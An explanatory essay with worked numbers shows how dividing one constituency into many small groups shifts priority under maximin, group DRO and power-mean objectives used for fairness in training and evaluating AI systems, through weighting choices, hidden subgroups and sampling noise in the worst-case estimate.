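# How splitting a constituency into small groups wins it priority under worst-case and inequality-averse objectives

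## What worst-case and inequality-averse objectives measure

Worst-case and inequality-averse objectives are rules for choosing or training an AI system, and they give extra weight to the people the system serves badly. Under a worst-case objective, a system's score is its result for the group that fares worst. Under an inequality-averse objective, every group contributes to the score, but a gain for a badly off group raises it by more than an equal gain for a well-off one. Someone has to decide what the groups are before either score can be computed. Both objectives come from welfare economics and political philosophy, where they are used to rank ways of dividing income or wellbeing, and both now appear often in research on fairness in machine learning.

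Suppose 5,000 people rate an AI assistant, half of them in the north of a country and half in the south. The two regions want different things from it, so each is a constituency, a set of people with a shared interest in what the system does. The developer's records list the north as one group of 2,500 and the south as 50 groups of 50, one for each district. This could happen unintentionally, for example if only the southern survey asked for a district. The south then makes up 50 of the 51 groups in the records, although it has only half the raters.

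### Utility, loss and standard error

Utility measures how well the system serves someone, and loss measures how badly. Here each rater marks the assistant's answer as helpful (utility 1) or unhelpful (utility 0), and loss is one minus utility. A group is any unit that the objective scores separately, whatever its size, so the north and each southern district are separate groups.

A group's utility is an average over its people, so the "worst off" is always the group with the lowest average. *APPA* (2026), which presents a method for training a language model on the preferences of several groups at once, reports both the average and the minimum score across groups, and takes the minimum over group averages. A person who fares terribly in a group that does well will not show up in that minimum.

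The 50 raters in a southern district are a sample of everyone there who uses the assistant. The district's true loss is the average over all of those users, which nobody observes, and its estimated loss is the average over the 50 raters. The standard error is the typical distance between the two, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For yes/no scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed average and n is the number of observations. If 40% of raters find the answers unhelpful, the standard error is about 0.01 for the north and about 0.07 for a single district.

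Even a standard error of 0.07 may be too small. The formula assumes independent observations, but 50 people in one district may share a dialect or a bad internet connection. On one reading-comprehension test where questions came in related clusters, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a separate problem in simulated test results, where the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate) contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. And if all 50 raters in a district say "helpful", the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

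### Three objectives and two systems

For now, we treat each region as one group, ignoring its districts, and assume that the developer knows the true utilities. System A gives the north 0.90 and the south 0.40. System B gives the north 0.60 and the south 0.55.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst-off group does best. The worst-off group gets 0.40 under A and 0.55 under B, so the choice is B.

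Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, applies the same idea to losses during training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a minimum over models of a maximum over groups:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss of model θ on group g]

Here θ is the model, g is a group and E is the average over everyone the group stands for. The largest loss is 0.60 under A and 0.45 under B, so the choice is again B. With loss defined as one minus utility, minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest utility, which is maximin. In practice the trainer minimizes the largest estimated loss, and estimated and true losses can differ most for small groups. In one model that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new data than on the training data for the smallest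 group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

The power mean covers the ground between the plain average and maximin. For group utilities u_i and weights w_i that add up to 1, it is

M_p = (Σ w_i u_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary weighted average. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean. As p goes to negative infinity, M_p approaches the utility of the worst-off group. With equal weights and p = −1, system A scores 1/(0.5/0.90 + 0.5/0.40), which is 0.554.

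| Objective | System A (0.90, 0.40) | System B (0.60, 0.55) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean, p = 1 | 0.650 | 0.575 | A |
| Power mean, p = 0 | 0.600 | 0.574 | A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.554 | 0.574 | B |
| Maximin (lowest utility) | 0.400 | 0.550 | B |
| Group DRO (largest loss) | 0.600 | 0.450 | B |

Under B, the north gets 0.30 less than under A, and the south gets 0.15 more. The choice between them changes somewhere between p = 0 and p = −1, so choosing the exponent is a moral judgment about how much the better-off may lose for the sake of the worse-off.

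Conventions for the exponent p differ, and mixing them up reverses the objective. From here on, power means of utilities use p at or below 1, where a lower p means stronger aversion to inequality. Power means of losses use p at or above 1 and approach the largest loss as p rises. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives both ranges from the requirement that evening out a fixed total among the groups must never make the score worse. He also shows that the utility and loss versions match at the plain average and at the worst case but can rank systems differently in between, so one is not generally the other with the sign changed.

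Other authors number the same scale differently. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when an AI tool should ask its user for more information, uses a parameter γ that is 0 for the average, 1 for the product of utilities and infinite for maximin. These values match p = 1 − γ. Copying γ = 2 into the formula above as p = 2 would give an objective that rewards inequality.

The analyst must also choose whether to weight groups by population or equally. In the 51-row file, population weights give the north 1/2 and each district 1/100. Equal weights give every row 1/51, so the south's districts together hold 98% of the weight. Maximin and group DRO don't use these weights, so a group of 50 can set the score as easily as a group of 2,500.

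### Why designers want them

An average can hide a badly served minority. If 5% of users see their utility fall from 0.90 to 0.40 and nothing changes for the rest, the overall average drops by only 0.025. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time on the worst of four groups of pictures. Similarly, when there were ten majority users for each minority user, a single model of users' preferences predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time. This is part of why Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train language models on a maximin objective instead.

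Newer language models still serve some users worse than others. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. For each one-point rise in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, answer quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The effect of any one aspect is small, but a writer who is weak in vocabulary is often weak in organization as well, so the losses add up. The less fluent prompts were machine translations from Chinese, so the exact figures may not apply to prompts people write themselves.

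*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) reports that shifting weight toward groups with a poor record raised the scores of the worst-served ones without lowering overall performance. However, Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, objects that averages neglect small groups, while worst-case objectives neglect the masses and are open to "minority rule", since only gains to the most disadvantaged group improve the score. He therefore favors power means with moderate exponents. These means reduce the problem, but someone still has to choose the list of groups.

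### What a finer division does

Recording the south as 50 districts can have three quite different effects, and an auditor who looks only at the final score can't tell them apart.

With equal group weights, splitting the south raises its share of the total weight from half to 98%, though no one's experience has changed. Population weights prevent this. Cousins gives that as a reason for having weights at all: when a group splits into parts with equal utility and its weight is divided among them, the power mean does not change.

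Splitting the south into districts can reveal real differences inside it. Perhaps people in one district speak a dialect that the assistant handles badly, and the regional average hides this just as a national average would hide the region's results. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found a similar pattern in three models of the time. They placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. Accuracy generally fell when the user had little education or was not a native speaker of English, and it fell furthest when both were true. Separate averages for education and for language would have understated how badly the models served people in both groups. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the biographies were partly caricatures and real users seldom introduce themselves this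 way, but the overlap is worth checking whatever the size of the gap.

A worst-case measure can also add noise. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos, dividing 790 clips by language. Clips whose language the software could not identify had the highest rate of wrongful flags, at 17% (2 of 12) against 9% (4 of 46) for English. With one fewer wrongful flag, the unidentified group's rate would have been slightly lower than the English one. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

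That result doesn't show that the classifier is fair, either, because twelve clips were too few to show whether anyone was worse off. Subasi and Chudziak did find a statistically significant disparity at an earlier stage, where they could use every clip. A fixed limit on text length let through less of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one.

Noise also affects what a system learns. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove an error bound for each group in a method that learns from users' choices between pairs of answers. The main term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of users expected from the group, so for one of 50 equal districts it is about seven times what it would be for the whole south. Overlapping categories increase the noise because K traits can produce up to 2^K combinations. Ten yes/no questions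 would divide the 5,000 raters into as many as 1,024 cells, averaging fewer than five people each. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts often drop the smallest cells or merge them into "other". This removes any real differences along with the noise.

Only a real difference is a good reason to give a group priority. Splitting one row into 50 adds no information about anybody's needs. If a district scores badly but another sample would probably reverse the result, the developer has reason to collect more ratings, because nobody yet knows whether the district needs help. Some people hold that communities deserve equal standing whatever their size, as when a federation gives every member state the same number of seats. That view is respectable, but a developer who holds it should write down the weights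 and defend them rather than let the level of detail in a survey form determine them.

The harm to watch for is a shift in what training optimizes. A group's share of optimization pressure is the fraction of the objective's total sensitivity that falls on that group's utility or loss. It equals the change in the score when that group's result changes slightly, divided by the sum of such changes over all groups. With two equally weighted groups, the plain average puts half of the pressure on each, and maximin puts all of it on the worse-off one. Capture occurs when a constituency gains a larger share than its true losses and size would give it. The south can gain such a share without anyone there wanting it, either through equal group weights or through noise alone. Even if the assistant served all 51 groups equally well, the lowest score in the file would very probably belong to a southern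 district.

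## Calculating what a split does when every group's welfare is known exactly

When the developer knows every group's true utility, chance plays no part, but splitting can still matter in two ways. Under equal group weights, a constituency gains pressure just by appearing more than once. Under any weights, if a constituency's members fare differently, listing them separately in the file can reveal a lower worst case.

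### Why identical parts should leave the score unchanged

Listing identical districts separately adds no information, so it should not change the score. Cousins formalizes this as a requirement called weighted symmetry. If two lists of groups, possibly of different lengths, have the same total weight at every utility level, they must get the same score. For example, splitting one group with weight 1/2 and utility 0.40 into 50 groups, each with weight 1/100 and utility 0.40, must not change the score.

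The power mean meets this requirement because it depends on the groups only through the sum Σ w_i u_i^p. Fifty terms of 1/100 × 0.40^p add up to 1/2 × 0.40^p. Cousins also proves that any objective that meets this requirement and five more axioms is a weighted power mean. The added axioms include that any gain raises the score and that doubling every utility doubles the score.

Giving every group equal weight violates weighted symmetry. The formula is still a power mean, but each row's weight changes whenever the number of rows changes. In the earlier example with two rows, system A scores higher than system B at p = 1, by 0.650 to 0.575. If the south is instead listed as 50 districts, and each system gives every district the utility it gave the south as a whole, A scores (0.90 + 50 × 0.40)/51, or 0.41, and B scores (0.60 + 50 × 0.55)/51, or 0.55. The split reverses the ranking even though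 nobody's utility has changed.

Equal weights do pass a weaker test. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) require an inequality measure to stay the same when the entire population is copied several times. If the north also appeared as 50 rows, each region would again have half the weight. The problem comes from dividing one constituency more finely than another.

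Some current methods give groups equal weight by default. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents a way to choose a short list of measurements, such as the questions on a health form, that has to work for several populations. Each population gets the same weight unless the paper states otherwise. One test divides income records by race and sex into six groups of between 294 and 18,038 records. Each group gets 17% of the weight, although the smallest has 1% of the records and the largest has 61%. Equal weights may be reasonable for a form that every clinic must use. But dividing the largest group by age would increase its people's total weight and reduce everyone else's, probably without anyone having decided that this should happen.

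*TriAlign* (2026), a method for aligning language models, multiplies the rewards of different social groups, counting each group once. Apart from a small constant added to each reward, this is equivalent to weighting the groups equally at p = 0. A group that entered the product twice would get double the weight.

Real districts are rarely exact copies, and weighted symmetry doesn't cover two groups with welfare of 0.40 and 0.41. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) addresses the same problem for near-duplicate tasks in a benchmark, and proposes weights that similar items partly share.

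### Calculating each group's share of the pressure

For the power mean, Lyu and colleagues derive the effect of a small change in one group's utility:

∂M_p/∂u_i = w_i u_i^(p−1) M_p^(1−p)

The last factor is the same for every group, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over all groups:

share of group i = w_i u_i^(p−1) / Σ_j w_j u_j^(p−1)

At p = 1, a group's share is its weight. At lower exponents, worse-off groups get more. If two groups have equal weights and one has half the other's utility, the worse-off group's share is 2^(1−p) times the other's, which is twice as large at p = 0, four times at p = −1 and 2,048 times at p = −10. The same formula works for losses when p is at least 1, and when p is above 1, a higher loss gives a group a larger share.

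A developer can also use the formula to choose whose answers to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) can collect human answers for only a fraction of the comparisons they need, and an AI model guesses the rest. They rank each possible question by the improvement they expect from asking it, multiplied by the person's weight and by (u_i + ε)^(p−1), where u_i measures how accurately the training data represent that person. The constant ε keeps the expression finite when utility is zero, but it also weakens the priority for the worse-off. At p = −5, a person at 0.6 would get about 11 times the priority of a person at 0.9 without ε, but only about 4 times with the paper's value of ε = 0.5. An auditor therefore has to use the shifted utilities, u_i + ε, to calculate the shares correctly.

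### Copying the worse-off group and copying the better-off one

Let constituency A have utility 4 and constituency B utility 2, with equal group weights. At p = −1, A contributes 4^(−2) = 1/16 to the sum and B contributes 2^(−2) = 1/4, so B's share is 80%. If B splits into five identical groups, it contributes 5/4 and its share rises to 95%. If A splits into five instead, it contributes 5/16 and its share rises from 20% to 56%, so the constituency that was already better off gets more than half of the pressure.

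| Objective | B's share, before and after B splits in five | A's share, before and after A splits in five |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 50% → 83% | 50% → 83% |
| p = 0 | 67% → 91% | 33% → 71% |
| p = −1 | 80% → 95% | 20% → 56% |
| p = −10 | 99.95% → 99.99% | 0.05% → 0.24% |
| Maximin | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Splitting into five copies multiplies a constituency's odds by five, where the odds are its own share of the pressure divided by everyone else's. This raises the share a lot when it starts out neither very small nor very large. At very low exponents, B already has nearly all the pressure and can gain little, while A's share is so small that five times as much is still tiny. B gains most at p = 1. A gains most near p = 0, and its gain shrinks quickly as p falls further. To hold half of the pressure, A would need 4 copies at p = −1 and 2,048 at p = −10, and under maximin no number of copies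 would be enough.

Splitting a group doesn't change which option maximin chooses, because maximin ignores weights, as Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024). Ding and colleagues prove that if exactly one way of spending the budget is best for the worst-off person, then for any fixed positive weights, every sufficiently low finite exponent also selects it.

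Shares describe the effect of small changes, and one might also want to know where the system ends up. Suppose the developer can move utility between A and B one for one, with 6 points in total. If each constituency is a single group, every exponent below 1 gives them 3 points each. If one of them appears as five groups, the optimum gives it 5^(1/(1−p)) times the other's utility:

- at p = 0, 5 points against 1
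- at p = −1, 4.15 against 1.85
- at p = −10, 3.22 against 2.78
- under maximin, 3 against 3

Here, the constituency with more rows finishes ahead at every finite exponent, whichever one started out worse off, but its lead shrinks as the exponent falls. A very low exponent is therefore a good defense against copying, but only when the utilities are known exactly, because with estimated utilities each extra row adds another chance of a low estimate.

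### Dividing a group whose members differ

Now suppose half of B's people have a welfare of 1 and the other half have a welfare of 3. Their average is 2, so maximin gives the whole system a score of 2. If the file lists the two halves as separate groups, the score is 1.

When each person belongs to exactly one group, dividing some of the groups further can never raise the minimum. A group's utility is the population-weighted average of its parts' utilities, so at least one part must be at or below the original group's utility. This holds for the worst-off group, so the new list contains a group at or below the old minimum. In the same way, a finer division can never lower the largest loss. The proof doesn't depend on group weights, so weighting groups by population doesn't protect against this kind of split.

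The result extends to power means with population weights and p below 1. Let a group with weight w and utility u split into parts with weights w_j and utilities u_j. Population weighting means the w_j add up to w and the w_j u_j add up to w u. The result then follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a function's values is at most its value at the average if the function curves downward, and at least that value if it curves upward.

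- For p between 0 and 1, x^p curves downward, so Σ w_j u_j^p is at most w u^p. The sum inside the power mean can only fall, and the score falls with it.
- At p = 0 the same argument works with the logarithm of x.
- For p below 0, x^p curves upward, so the sum can only rise. But the final step raises the sum to the power 1/p, which is negative, so a larger sum gives a lower score.

For finite exponents below 1, the score stays the same only if every part has the same utility as the group it came from. At p = 1, no division changes the score. Cousins proves the more general fact that power means are concave in the utilities for p at or below 1 and convex for p at or above 1. With population weights, a finer division can therefore raise a power mean of losses but never lower it.

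The extension fails when groups are weighted equally. If group A's welfare is 4 and group B's is 2, the score at p = −1 is 2.67. Splitting A into five groups, each with welfare 4, raises the score to 3.43, so a developer could report an improvement just by subdividing the people who were already doing well.

Different splits can also produce the same score. Listing B's halves separately at 1 and 3, with population weights, lowers the p = −1 score from 2.67 to 2.18. Listing B as five identical groups at 2, with equal group weights, lowers it by exactly the same amount. Only the first split reveals people who are worse off than B's average, so an auditor has to look at the group utilities and the weights to tell the two apart.

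The split also redistributes pressure within B. At p = −1, B's share before the split was 80%, or 40% for each half, since each half makes up half of B's average. After the split, with population weights, the half at 1 gets 81% and the half at 3 gets 9%. B gains ten points overall, but its better-off half loses most of its share. Members of a constituency may therefore disagree about whether to split.

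If everyone is in one group, every power mean equals the overall average, whatever the exponent. Splitting lowers the score furthest when each person is a separate group, because the score then reflects all of the inequality between people. The exponent can only affect how the score treats inequality between the listed groups, so choosing "p = −1" settles very little until someone has chosen the list. One-person groups can also make an objective useless. If the developer treats each yes/no rating as a person's utility, a single "unhelpful" then gives a score of zero under maximin and under every power mean with p at or below 0, so almost any two real systems would tie.

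Speicher and colleagues prove a similar result for inequality measures that separate into a between-group part and a within-group part. Dividing the groups by a further attribute never lowers the between-group part, and when each group has one person, that part accounts for all of the inequality. In their example of ten people in three groups, overall inequality is 0.2 on their index, of which 0.025 is between groups.

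It follows that nobody should compare scores from different divisions as if they measured the same thing. On the income data, Lyu and colleagues report how much the chosen measurements improve predictions for the group that benefits least. The figure is 0.043 when they divide people by sex, and 0.021 when they divide them by race and sex. It would be a mistake to conclude that the second set of measurements is half as good. (The comparison isn't a clean illustration of the theorem either. The two tests use slightly different records, each group trains its own model, and a result for 294 records is noisy.)

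### When a lower value is real information

Dividing groups more finely can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a drop in the minimum is not by itself evidence that anyone has found a neglected group. Whether it is evidence depends on how the boundary was drawn.

Sometimes the finer groups reveal a serious harm. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier gives the favorable result to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Men and women each get it 50% of the time, and so do black and white people, so an audit by sex or by race alone finds no disparity. An audit by both finds two groups that never get it. If the favorable result counts as utility 1, the split lowers the minimum from 0.5 to 0, which the developer needed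 to know. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that methods often satisfy a fairness condition on each attribute alone but violate it on combinations.

A lower measured value can also lead to a better choice. Suppose one system leaves B's halves at 1 and 3, and another gives both of them 1.9, with A well above 2 under either. If B is a single group, maximin selects the first system, because B's average of 2 is more than 1.9. If the halves are separate groups, the minimums are 1 and 1.9, so maximin selects the second. Splitting B therefore lowers the measured minimum from 2 to 1.9 but raises the welfare of the worst-off people from 1 to 1.9.

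But almost any group whose members fare differently can yield a worse-off subgroup if someone sorts the members by outcome and separates those at the bottom. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to "the people it misclassified". They call this overfitting, and they count only groups that a limited set of rules can pick out from attributes like race and sex.

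When there is no noise, the low number for a group sorted by outcome is accurate, because the people in it are badly off. I think sorting this way still has two problems. The first is that the boundary gives the developer nothing to act on. If the people whose welfare is 1 speak a dialect that the assistant handles badly, the developer can collect data in that dialect and expect the next speaker to have the same trouble. If they share only a bad result, nobody can tell which new users belong with them.

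The second complaint, about comparison, matters more for priority. With A at 4 and B at 2, maximin gives all priority to B. Suppose half of A's people are at 1 and half at 7, and A's representatives get the two halves listed separately. A's lower half is now the lowest group, so all priority moves from B to A. One split along a real difference within A is enough to do this, whereas copying A could never do it under maximin because every copy would still be at 4.

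That is not capture if everyone in B is at 2, because the people at 1 are worse off and the coarse list was hiding them. But if half of B's people are at 0.5 and half at 3.5, the people most in need are in B, and they have lost their priority because nobody divided B in the same way. The low value for A's lower half is accurate in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the developer looked equally closely at everyone else. So a developer who accepts a new boundary inside one constituency should divide all the others by the same attribute before moving any priority. Choosing the attribute before seeing the outcomes also helps, since otherwise a constituency can try many attributes and propose only the one that makes it look worst off.

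## Calculating how badly off the worst group will look by chance

A developer can draw sensible boundaries in advance, divide every constituency in the same way, and still give priority to the wrong people, because the developer sees only estimated losses and the largest of many estimates is usually too large. A group may have the largest estimated loss because its people are badly off, or because its sample happened to include unusually many dissatisfied raters. Chance becomes the more likely explanation as groups get smaller and more numerous, and the size of its effect is easy to calculate.

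### How far the worst estimate lies above the truth

Suppose n people fall into K groups of equal size, and every group has the same true loss. Let σ be the standard deviation of loss between individuals. For a yes/no loss with a true rate of q, σ is √(q(1 − q)). Each group has n/K people, so its standard error is

σ/√(n/K) = σ√(K/n)

Dividing the same people into four times as many groups doubles the standard error of each.

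The other quantity needed is how many standard errors the worst group lies above the truth on average. Unless the groups are very small, their errors roughly follow a normal curve. Let Z_i be group i's error measured in standard errors, and let E stand for an average over repeated samples. A short argument gives an upper limit:

- For any positive number t, e^(t·max Z) is one of the K terms e^(t·Z_i), so it is at most their sum.
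- For a normal error, E[e^(t·Z)] = e^(t²/2), so E[e^(t·max Z)] is at most K·e^(t²/2).
- By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[max Z]) is at most E[e^(t·max Z)], and therefore also at most K·e^(t²/2).
- Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K).

Multiplying by the standard error gives the usual approximation for the excess, meaning how far the worst estimated loss lies above the true loss:

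excess ≈ σ√(2K ln K / n)

This formula shows how the excess grows, but its values are too high for practical use. For 50 groups it puts the worst one 2.80 standard errors above the truth, while the exact average is 2.25. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend dropping the approximation unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". Even for a million draws it gives 5.26, while the exact figure is 4.86. They suggest using the point on the normal curve with a fraction 0.56/K of the area to its right, which any spreadsheet can compute. This gives 2.28 for 50 groups. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)^4, which gives 2.25 for 50 groups and 2.50 for 100.

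The table applies both versions to 2,500 people whose true loss is 20% in every group, so that σ is 0.4.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error (percentage points) | Average worst estimate, exact normal values | The same, using √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1.1 | 20.6% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 250 | 2.5 | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.7 | 32.7% | 35.8% |
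| 100 | 25 | 8.0 | 40.1% | 44.3% |

Most of the growth in the average worst estimate comes from the groups getting smaller. Between 10 groups and 50, the standard error rises by a factor of 2.2, while the number of standard errors to the worst group rises by a factor of only about 1.5, from 1.54 to 2.25. If the developer collected enough ratings to keep 50 people in each group, the same increase in the number of groups would raise the average worst estimate only from 28.7% to 32.7%.

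### Two constituencies that are equally well off

Suppose two constituencies, A and B, have 2,500 raters each and a true loss of 20% everywhere. If each is a single group, each has the higher estimated loss half the time. The higher estimate averages 20.5%, so the noise does little harm.

If B is listed as 50 groups of 50 and A is left whole, A's estimate stays close to 20%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The worst of B's groups has an average estimated loss of about 33%. The normal curve gives 32.7%, and an exact calculation with yes/no ratings gives 33.4%, because counts of this kind have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. In 98% of surveys, the worst of B's groups would have an estimated loss between 28% and 40%.

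One of B's 50 groups also looks worst almost every time. For A to look worst, its estimate would have to exceed all 50 of B's, which would happen in far fewer than one survey in a million. B's advantage is larger than the number of groups alone would suggest. If all 51 groups were the same size, A would come out worst in one survey in 51, but A's large sample keeps its estimate near the truth, so its estimate is less likely to be the most extreme.

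Chance alone determines which of B's groups comes out worst. In a second survey, a different group would probably come out worst, and the estimated loss for the first survey's worst group would average 20%. B's best group appears to have a loss of about 7%. The high and low errors cancel in an ordinary average of everyone's ratings, but a worst-case objective uses only the highest estimate.

Dividing A into 50 groups as well gives 100 groups of 50, and each constituency again has the worst estimate half the time. But the average worst estimate rises to about 34%. So dividing everyone by the same attribute can remove one constituency's advantage over another while making the measured worst case less accurate.

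The excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters in each group. To bring it down to one percentage point with 50 groups, the developer would need about 8,100 raters per group instead of 50.

### When the divided constituency is better off

The noise can also reverse the true order. If B's true loss is 12% in every group and A's is still 20%, the standard error in each of B's groups falls to 4.6 points, because ratings vary less at 12% than at 20%. B's worst group still appears to have a loss of 0.12 + 2.25 × 0.046, or about 22%, and the exact figure for yes/no ratings is 23%. Both are above A's 20%.

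B comes out worst in about 89% of surveys, although everyone in B is better served than the average person in A. Maximin would then give B all the priority, when its true losses would have given it none. This meets the definition of capture, even if nobody in B did anything to cause it.

The same 5,000 ratings are enough to show that A is worse off. If B were treated as one group, the gap between the constituencies would be nearly eight times its standard error, so A would look worse practically every time. The developer loses this accuracy by comparing one accurate estimate for A with the highest of 50 inaccurate estimates for B. With B split this way, its true loss would have to fall to about 10%, half of A's, before A had an even chance of being recognized as worse off.

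The group that looks worst can also really be worse off than the others. If one of B's groups had a true loss of 50%, it would come out worst in nearly every survey, and its estimate would be about right on average. Chance matters most when the true losses of many groups differ little compared with the standard errors of their estimates.

### When errors are related or groups differ in size

The calculation assumes independent ratings. When people within a group share sources of error, the true standard error is larger, and the excess grows in proportion to it. Doubling the standard error in the 20% example would make B's worst group appear to be at 45%.

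Errors that all groups share, by contrast, reduce the excess. A confusing survey question, for example, might raise every group's estimate together, which wouldn't make any one group stand out. If half of the variance in each of B's estimates came from a shared source, the excess would be multiplied by √(1/2), and the worst group's estimate would be 29% on average. The exact values in the table assume independence between groups, but the √(2 ln K) limit holds without that assumption.

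Counting groups can be very misleading when their sizes are unequal, because a single small group can add as much noise to the maximum as splitting everyone into several equal groups. Suppose B consists of one group of 2,450 people and one of 50. Its worst estimate then averages 22.3%, slightly more than the 22.1% it would average with five equal groups of 500.

### The bias in a power mean

Power means respond to noise in every group's estimate, and for moderate exponents the effect is far smaller. Suppose every group has true utility u. When the estimates are close to u, the power mean is approximately

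M_p ≈ (weighted average of the estimates) − (1 − p)/(2u) × (weighted variance of the estimates across groups)

The first term is right on average. The second is a penalty for inequality, and it applies even when the only inequality is noise. With K equal groups, each estimate has variance σ²K/n. The variance across groups averages (K − 1)/K times that, because the estimates also pull their own average up or down. Multiplying everything out gives

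bias ≈ −(1 − p)(K − 1)σ² / (2nu)

The same formula holds for groups of unequal size if each group is weighted by its population, because a small group's noisier estimate is offset by its smaller weight. Equal group weights remove this offset. For the file with A as one group and B as 50, all at utility 0.80, the bias at p = −1 is about −0.002 under population weights and nearly twice that under equal weights.

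For B's 2,500 people alone, in 50 groups, the formula gives a bias of −0.002 at p = 0, −0.004 at p = −1 and −0.022 at p = −10, compared with about −0.13 for the minimum. A developer who reports a power mean with p = −1 therefore understates B's welfare by less than half a percentage point.

Noise also changes the shares of optimization pressure. The next table gives B's average share when the developer calculates the shares from estimated utilities. It uses population weights, with A as one group and B as 50.

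| Objective | B's share, both losses 20% | B's share at 12%, true utilities | B's share at 12%, estimated utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| p = −1 | 50.4% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| p = −10 | 59% | 26% | 30% |
| Maximin | almost 100% | 0% | 89% |

A low exponent protects against copying when utilities are known exactly, but it does harm when they are estimated with noise, because it multiplies the influence of whichever estimates happen to come out low. At p = −1, noise barely changes the pressure, and population weights already remove the gain from copying. A developer who finds p = −1 morally acceptable therefore avoids most of both problems, while one who insists on maximin has to deal with the noise in some other way.

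The bias formula fails when the noise is too large for the approximation. The bias it gives grows without limit as p falls, but a power mean can never be lower than the lowest utility. For B, the formula gives a larger bias than the minimum has once p is below about −64, which is impossible. At p = −10 the formula is still tolerable, and the true bias is about −0.024.

The formula also fails when p is zero or negative and an estimated utility can be zero. Suppose B's people are in 500 groups of five. At p = 0 the formula gives a bias of only −0.02. But with a true loss of 20%, there is about a 15% chance that all five raters in at least one group say "unhelpful". That group's estimated utility is then zero, which makes the geometric mean for all 2,500 people zero.

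### How much data an estimate needs

The formulas so far assume equal true utilities and, in places, normal errors. Cousins proves results that need neither assumption. Power means of utilities are concave for p at or below 1, so by Jensen's inequality noise does not raise the estimated score on average. Power means of losses are convex for p at or above 1, so noise does not lower the estimated score on average.

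For losses, the error also has a ceiling. Changing the groups' losses can't change a power mean with p ≥ 1 by more than the largest change in any one group. Cousins uses this to bound the average estimate when there are K groups with m people in each:

true score ≤ average estimated score ≤ true score + r·ln(eK)/(3m) + √(2v·ln(eK)/m)

Here r is the largest possible loss, e is about 2.718, and v measures how much individual losses vary. For p above 2, v is the largest variance in any group. With 50 groups of 50 and a 20% loss everywhere, the upper bound on the estimate's average is 41% and the actual average is 33%, so the bound holds but is loose. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K, or a little faster when m is small, so extra groups raise it little if each one adds its own raters. When the total number of people is fixed, m shrinks as K grows, and the bound rises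 about as fast as the excess derived earlier.

A single bound for all groups can be needlessly pessimistic. In an example from Cousins, one group's utility is 4, give or take 1, and another's is 9, give or take 8. The single bound leaves the minimum uncertain by 8 in either direction, but the two ranges together show that it must lie between 1 and 5. The example also shows that a noisy group that appears to be doing well might be the worst off, since the second group's utility could be as low as 1.

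Utilities with p between 0 and 1 have no comparable guarantee because of groups near zero. Cousins considers two equally weighted groups. Everyone in the first has utility 1. In the second, a fraction q of people have utility 1 and the rest have 0, so the geometric mean of the two groups' averages is √q. If q is 0.0004, the true score is 0.02, but the developer would need to sample about 7,500 people from the second group for a 95% chance of seeing even one with utility 1. Until one appears, the data look the same as they would if the true score were zero.

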